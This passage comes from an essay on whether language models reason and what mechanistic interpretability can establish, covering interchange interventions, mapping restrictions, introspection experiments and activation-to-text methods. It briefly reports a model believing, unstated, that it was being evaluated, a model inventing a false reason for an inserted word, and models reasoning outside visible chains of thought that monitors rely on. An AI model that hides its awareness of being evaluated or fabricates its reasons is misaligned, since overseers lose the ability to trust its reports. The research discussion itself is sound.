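Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses. Researchers could stop expecting a unique explanation and accept any that lets them predict and control the network. They could also adopt stricter criteria, or require several kinds of evidence to agree.

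The ambiguity matters here only if the algorithms that fit a network differ in a way that affects whether it reasons. Both ways of computing "exclusive or" combine intermediate results, so someone who thinks this is what reasoning requires doesn't need to know which one the network uses. The ambiguity would be a serious problem if a lookup table and a general rule both passed every test. The two hardly differ when there are only four possible inputs, but a task with millions gives researchers many more chances to tell them apart. But a large network also has many more places where an algorithm might seem to fit.

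To match an algorithm to a network, researchers use a mapping that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables and back. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if this mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm fits any network that computes the same function, given fairly weak assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that some pattern of activations can produce each possible output.

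Roughly, a powerful enough mapping can carry out the algorithm itself. It can identify the input from the activations, calculate a + b, and, after a swap, produce whatever activations make the network give the predicted output. The swap then succeeds even if the network never added a and b.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed this with untrained language models, whose weights were still random. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. With a complicated mapping, an algorithm for this task reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. An untrained model has not learned to complete these sentences, so the perfect score here is not evidence of how the model works.

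### Rocks and walls

Hilary Putnam had already raised this problem in 1988, when he argued that every ordinary physical object implements every program of a certain simple kind. Suppose a program goes from state A to state B and back to A. A rock's physical condition is always changing slightly, so we can call its condition in the first second "A", in the next second "B" and in the third "A" again. By this standard, the rock has run the program. John Searle similarly suggested that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor. If they were right, we would learn nothing about a model from being told that it carries digits, because the same would be true of a rock.

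David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that an object implements a program only if it *would* also have done what the program requires had it been in a different state. Labeling the series of states a rock passes through doesn't show that. He also required separate parts of the program's state to correspond to separate parts of the object.

Interchange interventions test the first requirement directly, because researchers put a network into a different state and observe what it does. A language model that passes is in a much better position than the rock. But if the mapping is unrestricted, a model can pass without meeting the second requirement. The algorithm's variables are separate under the mapping, but they may correspond to nothing separate in the network itself. In that case, the person who devised the mapping supplied the structure, as with the rock.

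### Restricting the mapping

The obvious remedy is to limit what the mapping can do. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which looks for algorithms in the language model Alpaca, allows the mapping only to rotate the activations, so each variable must correspond to certain directions in activation space. Sutter and colleagues agree that not every algorithm fits if mappings have to be linear, as rotations are.

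Swapping internal values can still make a network seem to compute a step that it doesn't. Suppose a network keeps a, b and c in separate units and adds all three in one step at the end. A rotation lets us describe the first two units by their sum and difference instead. If the input is 1, 2 and 3, the sum is 3 and the difference is −1. Replacing that sum with 10, the sum from the input 4, 6 and 9, while leaving the difference alone changes the units to 4.5 and 5.5. The network then outputs 4.5 + 5.5 + 3 = 13, just as it would if it had added a and b first. We could do the same with b and c, so the network would seem to add each pair first, although it adds all three numbers at once. One clue that the result is misleading is that the swap produced values such as 4.5, which never occur in these units when the inputs are whole numbers.

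Requiring each variable to correspond to particular neurons would solve this problem, since no neuron holds a + b. Researchers largely gave up on single neurons because many of them respond to several unrelated things, but two recent works give reasons for more optimism. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output, as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model responds to prompts about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and to prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" to the output in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and proposes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers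 can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

If we allow only simple mappings, we may miss things a model really does. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks encode some concepts in ways that no linear mapping would find. But if we allow complicated mappings, we may credit the model with things it doesn't do. Sutter and colleagues think nobody has a principled way to choose between these risks.

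Researchers can still check a mapping by trying the same kind on an untrained copy of the model. If it works equally well there, the match probably comes from the mapping rather than from anything the model learned. Sutter and colleagues found that as training went on, simpler mappings were enough for a perfect score, which is what we would expect if the model was gradually learning something like the algorithm. Researchers can also fit a mapping on one set of problems and test it, unchanged, on a different kind. In one such test, the directions that represented the board in normal games of Othello also worked for games with altered rules.

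### What would count for and against each claim

With these precautions, experiments can distinguish between the main claims people make about how a model gets its answers.

| Claim | A finding that would support it | A finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: the model retrieves a stored answer to this problem | Disabling a few components removes this answer but leaves similar problems unaffected | Swapping an intermediate result gives the correct answer to a different problem, including problems absent from the training data |
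| Shortcuts: many partial rules each favour some answers | Disabling the components for one rule mostly affects the problems that the rule covers, and mistakes occur where the rules give the right answer too little support | One mechanism accounts for the answers even where the known shortcuts would fail |
| General rule: the model uses a procedure that ignores subject matter | The same swaps work for familiar words, invented words and unbelievable conclusions | The swaps work only for familiar material, or work equally well in an untrained model |
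| After-the-fact text: the model settles on its answer and then writes steps that do not affect it | The answer is already fixed before the steps begin, and changing what the steps mean does not change it | Changing a step changes the answer in the way the step's meaning predicts |

More than one claim may be true of the same answer. The small model that learned to follow chains of variables had both a shortcut and a general rule. The last claim is about the written text, so it can be true alongside any of the others. For example, a model could apply a general rule before it writes anything and then produce a paragraph that has no effect on the answer.

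Evidence against a claim is also less conclusive than it looks. If a researcher disables a component and the answer stays the same, that component may still have contributed to the original answer, because another component could have done the same job once it was disabled.

### Looking for a taking

None of these claims addresses Boghossian's condition that a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion, but an experiment could bear on it. Suppose we tell a model that a car's fuel gauge reads empty. One prompt adds that the gauge works, and another that it has been stuck for years. The model concludes that the tank is empty only in the first case. We could look for activations that differ according to whether the reading is good evidence, and swap them between the two prompts without changing those that represent the reading. If the model's conclusion changed, we would have found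 a state that represents the reading as evidence and affects what the model concludes from it.

This would be closer to a taking than anything in the circuits researchers have described so far. But a critic could say that we had only found another premise, "the gauge works", and ask what moves the model from both premises to the conclusion. This is the Tortoise's question to Achilles, and the critic could ask it again about any further state we found. If Valaris is right that we take our premises to support a conclusion *in* drawing it, there may be no separate state to swap, so failing to find one would not show that the model does no taking.

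Boghossian later held that a taking can be a tacit belief that someone can state if challenged. If so, it matters whether a model's statements about itself depend on its internal states or are only what a person would say. In 2025 Anthropic reported evidence that its models have a "limited but functional ability to introspect". Its researchers recorded the activations associated with a concept, added them to the model's activations in an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, even with the best settings.

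In another experiment, the researchers inserted an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the word was intentional. The model usually replied that the word was an accident. When they also added the activations for "bread" to the part of the conversation before the reply, the model was more likely to reply that the word was intentional and give a reason for it.

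The text was the same in both cases, so the model's reports must have depended partly on its earlier activations. But its claim to have meant the word was false, and it invented a reason, much as people invented reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. The experiments also concern single concepts, such as bread. To test taking directly, researchers would have to change whether the model represented one thing as evidence for another, then check whether its account of its reasons changed accordingly.

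Later work tries to read a model's states without asking the model about them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. They rewarded both copies according to how accurate the reconstruction was. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it and found cases where, in the researchers' words, "Claude believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated". The researchers checked these findings with independent methods.

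A description such as "the gauge is stuck, so the reading means nothing" would be a good clue to where a taking might be. But the training rewards reconstruction and does not directly reward accuracy or readability. Even an accurate description might include information that the model has but never uses, like a + b in the tiny network. A researcher would still have to change the activations and see what happened.

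### What a circuit can't show by itself

The word "believed" in that report claims more than anyone can tell from a set of activations. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal states that represent the world, because they satisfy the leading theories of representation. They are less sure that models have beliefs and desires. Nearly every theory of belief also requires stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for those suggestive but inconclusive. If a model treated the gauge as broken in one sentence and relied on it in the next, we might accept that it represented the gauge as broken but doubt that it believed this.

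Chalmers argued in 2025 for propositional interpretability. Finding features for Dallas and Texas shows that a model represents a city and a state, but not whether it believes that Dallas is in Texas, supposes it, or wonders whether it is true. He proposes that researchers aim for "thought logging", a running record of such attitudes as they change. This record would be much more useful than a list of features for deciding whether a model infers, because on most accounts an inference goes from some attitudes to others. However, designers would need a theory of what distinguishes a belief from a supposition before they could build the log, so they could not get that theory from it.

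Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, are more confident about what researchers have already found. They distinguish three levels of understanding. The first, conceptual understanding, is connecting different appearances of the same thing. For example, a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it said that it was the bridge, which suggests that the feature was more than a mere correlate. The next level is connecting concepts into facts about the world and keeping track of changes. The highest is finding a principle that unifies many facts. In some small networks, this seems to happen after a long period of memorising, when the network suddenly begins to solve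 new problems and its internal workings usually become simpler.

Beckmann and Queloz think these discoveries make it hard to maintain that models only imitate patterns in language. But they say the findings support this conclusion only when combined with a theory of understanding, and theirs assumes that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected. Someone who thinks understanding requires consciousness could accept every experimental result and still reject the conclusion. Beckmann and Queloz also distinguish understanding from abstract reasoning that applies to any subject, so showing that a model has all three kinds of understanding would not settle whether it reasons.

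What a finding inside a model could settle depends on the account of inference. A circuit that applied modus ponens to invented words could meet Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's conditions for inference without meeting Boghossian's. For Brandom, it matters whether other people can hold the model to what it says, and this depends partly on how they treat it. An experiment on the model's activations might show that it uses a record of its earlier statements to avoid contradicting them, but could not show that it is answerable for them.

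### Mechanisms and reasons

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that neural networks contain explanations of their own outputs, and that interpretability researchers extract them. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it predicts the model's outputs, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match what the model computes at each layer. For example, "it carries digits" would be a behaviourally faithful explanation of the program that looks up sums in a table, since the answers are the same, but not an explanatorily faithful one.

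Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that a network's internal mechanisms contain the reason for its prediction. In this sense of "reason", the lookup table also has a reason for answering 85, which is that its entry for 47 + 38 is 85. They accept that some of the explanations inside a network will be memorised answers or unreliable rules of thumb. They are describing causal explanations, and whether any of these are also the model's reasons is a separate question.

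Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that the usual tools for explaining a program's classifications do not give the program's reasons. Suppose a bank's program rejects a loan application, and one of these tools reports that the applicant's low income made the most difference. Graff argues that this report does not give the program's reason on either of the two main views about reasons, though other philosophers have said that such reports do.

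If reasons are causes or dispositions, they must involve some attitude about what counts in favour of what, and it is unclear how the states of such a program could amount to an attitude of that kind. If giving someone's reasons means showing what was good about the decision from their point of view, we must be able to say accurately why they thought low income mattered. There is an answer only if the program has recognisable concerns and beliefs, and Graff thinks it has none.

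This is a better argument than the dismissal because it identifies something the program lacks and does not assume that a complete causal explanation excludes reasons. It is convincing for the bank's program, but a language model is a harder case. The model will answer questions about why low income matters, though its answers may be inaccurate. An experiment like the one with the fuel gauge might also find a state in the model that works like an attitude about what counts as evidence. Graff could still deny that a state with the right effects is such an attitude. But a sceptic who says this needs to explain what else an attitude requires, and should be able to say whether people's brain states have it.

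### How much researchers can explain

Researchers are still far from a complete account of how any large language model works. On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change in its priorities (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components and describing how those interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Translating activations into text has gone better, and Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, though the team does not think they are reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

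Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, when they turned from ambitious efforts at reverse-engineering models to more practical problems. Cammarata's essay shows that not everyone in the field has become less hopeful about the original aim.

Looking inside models is becoming more important. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The more a model can work out in its activations, the less we can learn from its chain of thought about whether it reasoned.

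The lack of a complete account affects the two sides of the debate differently. To show that a model reached one answer through an intermediate result, researchers need to understand only the part of the model that produced that answer, though this does not show that the model usually works this way. To show by experiment that a model *never* reasons, they would have to rule out reasoning in every part of it, on every kind of problem, which they are far from able to do.
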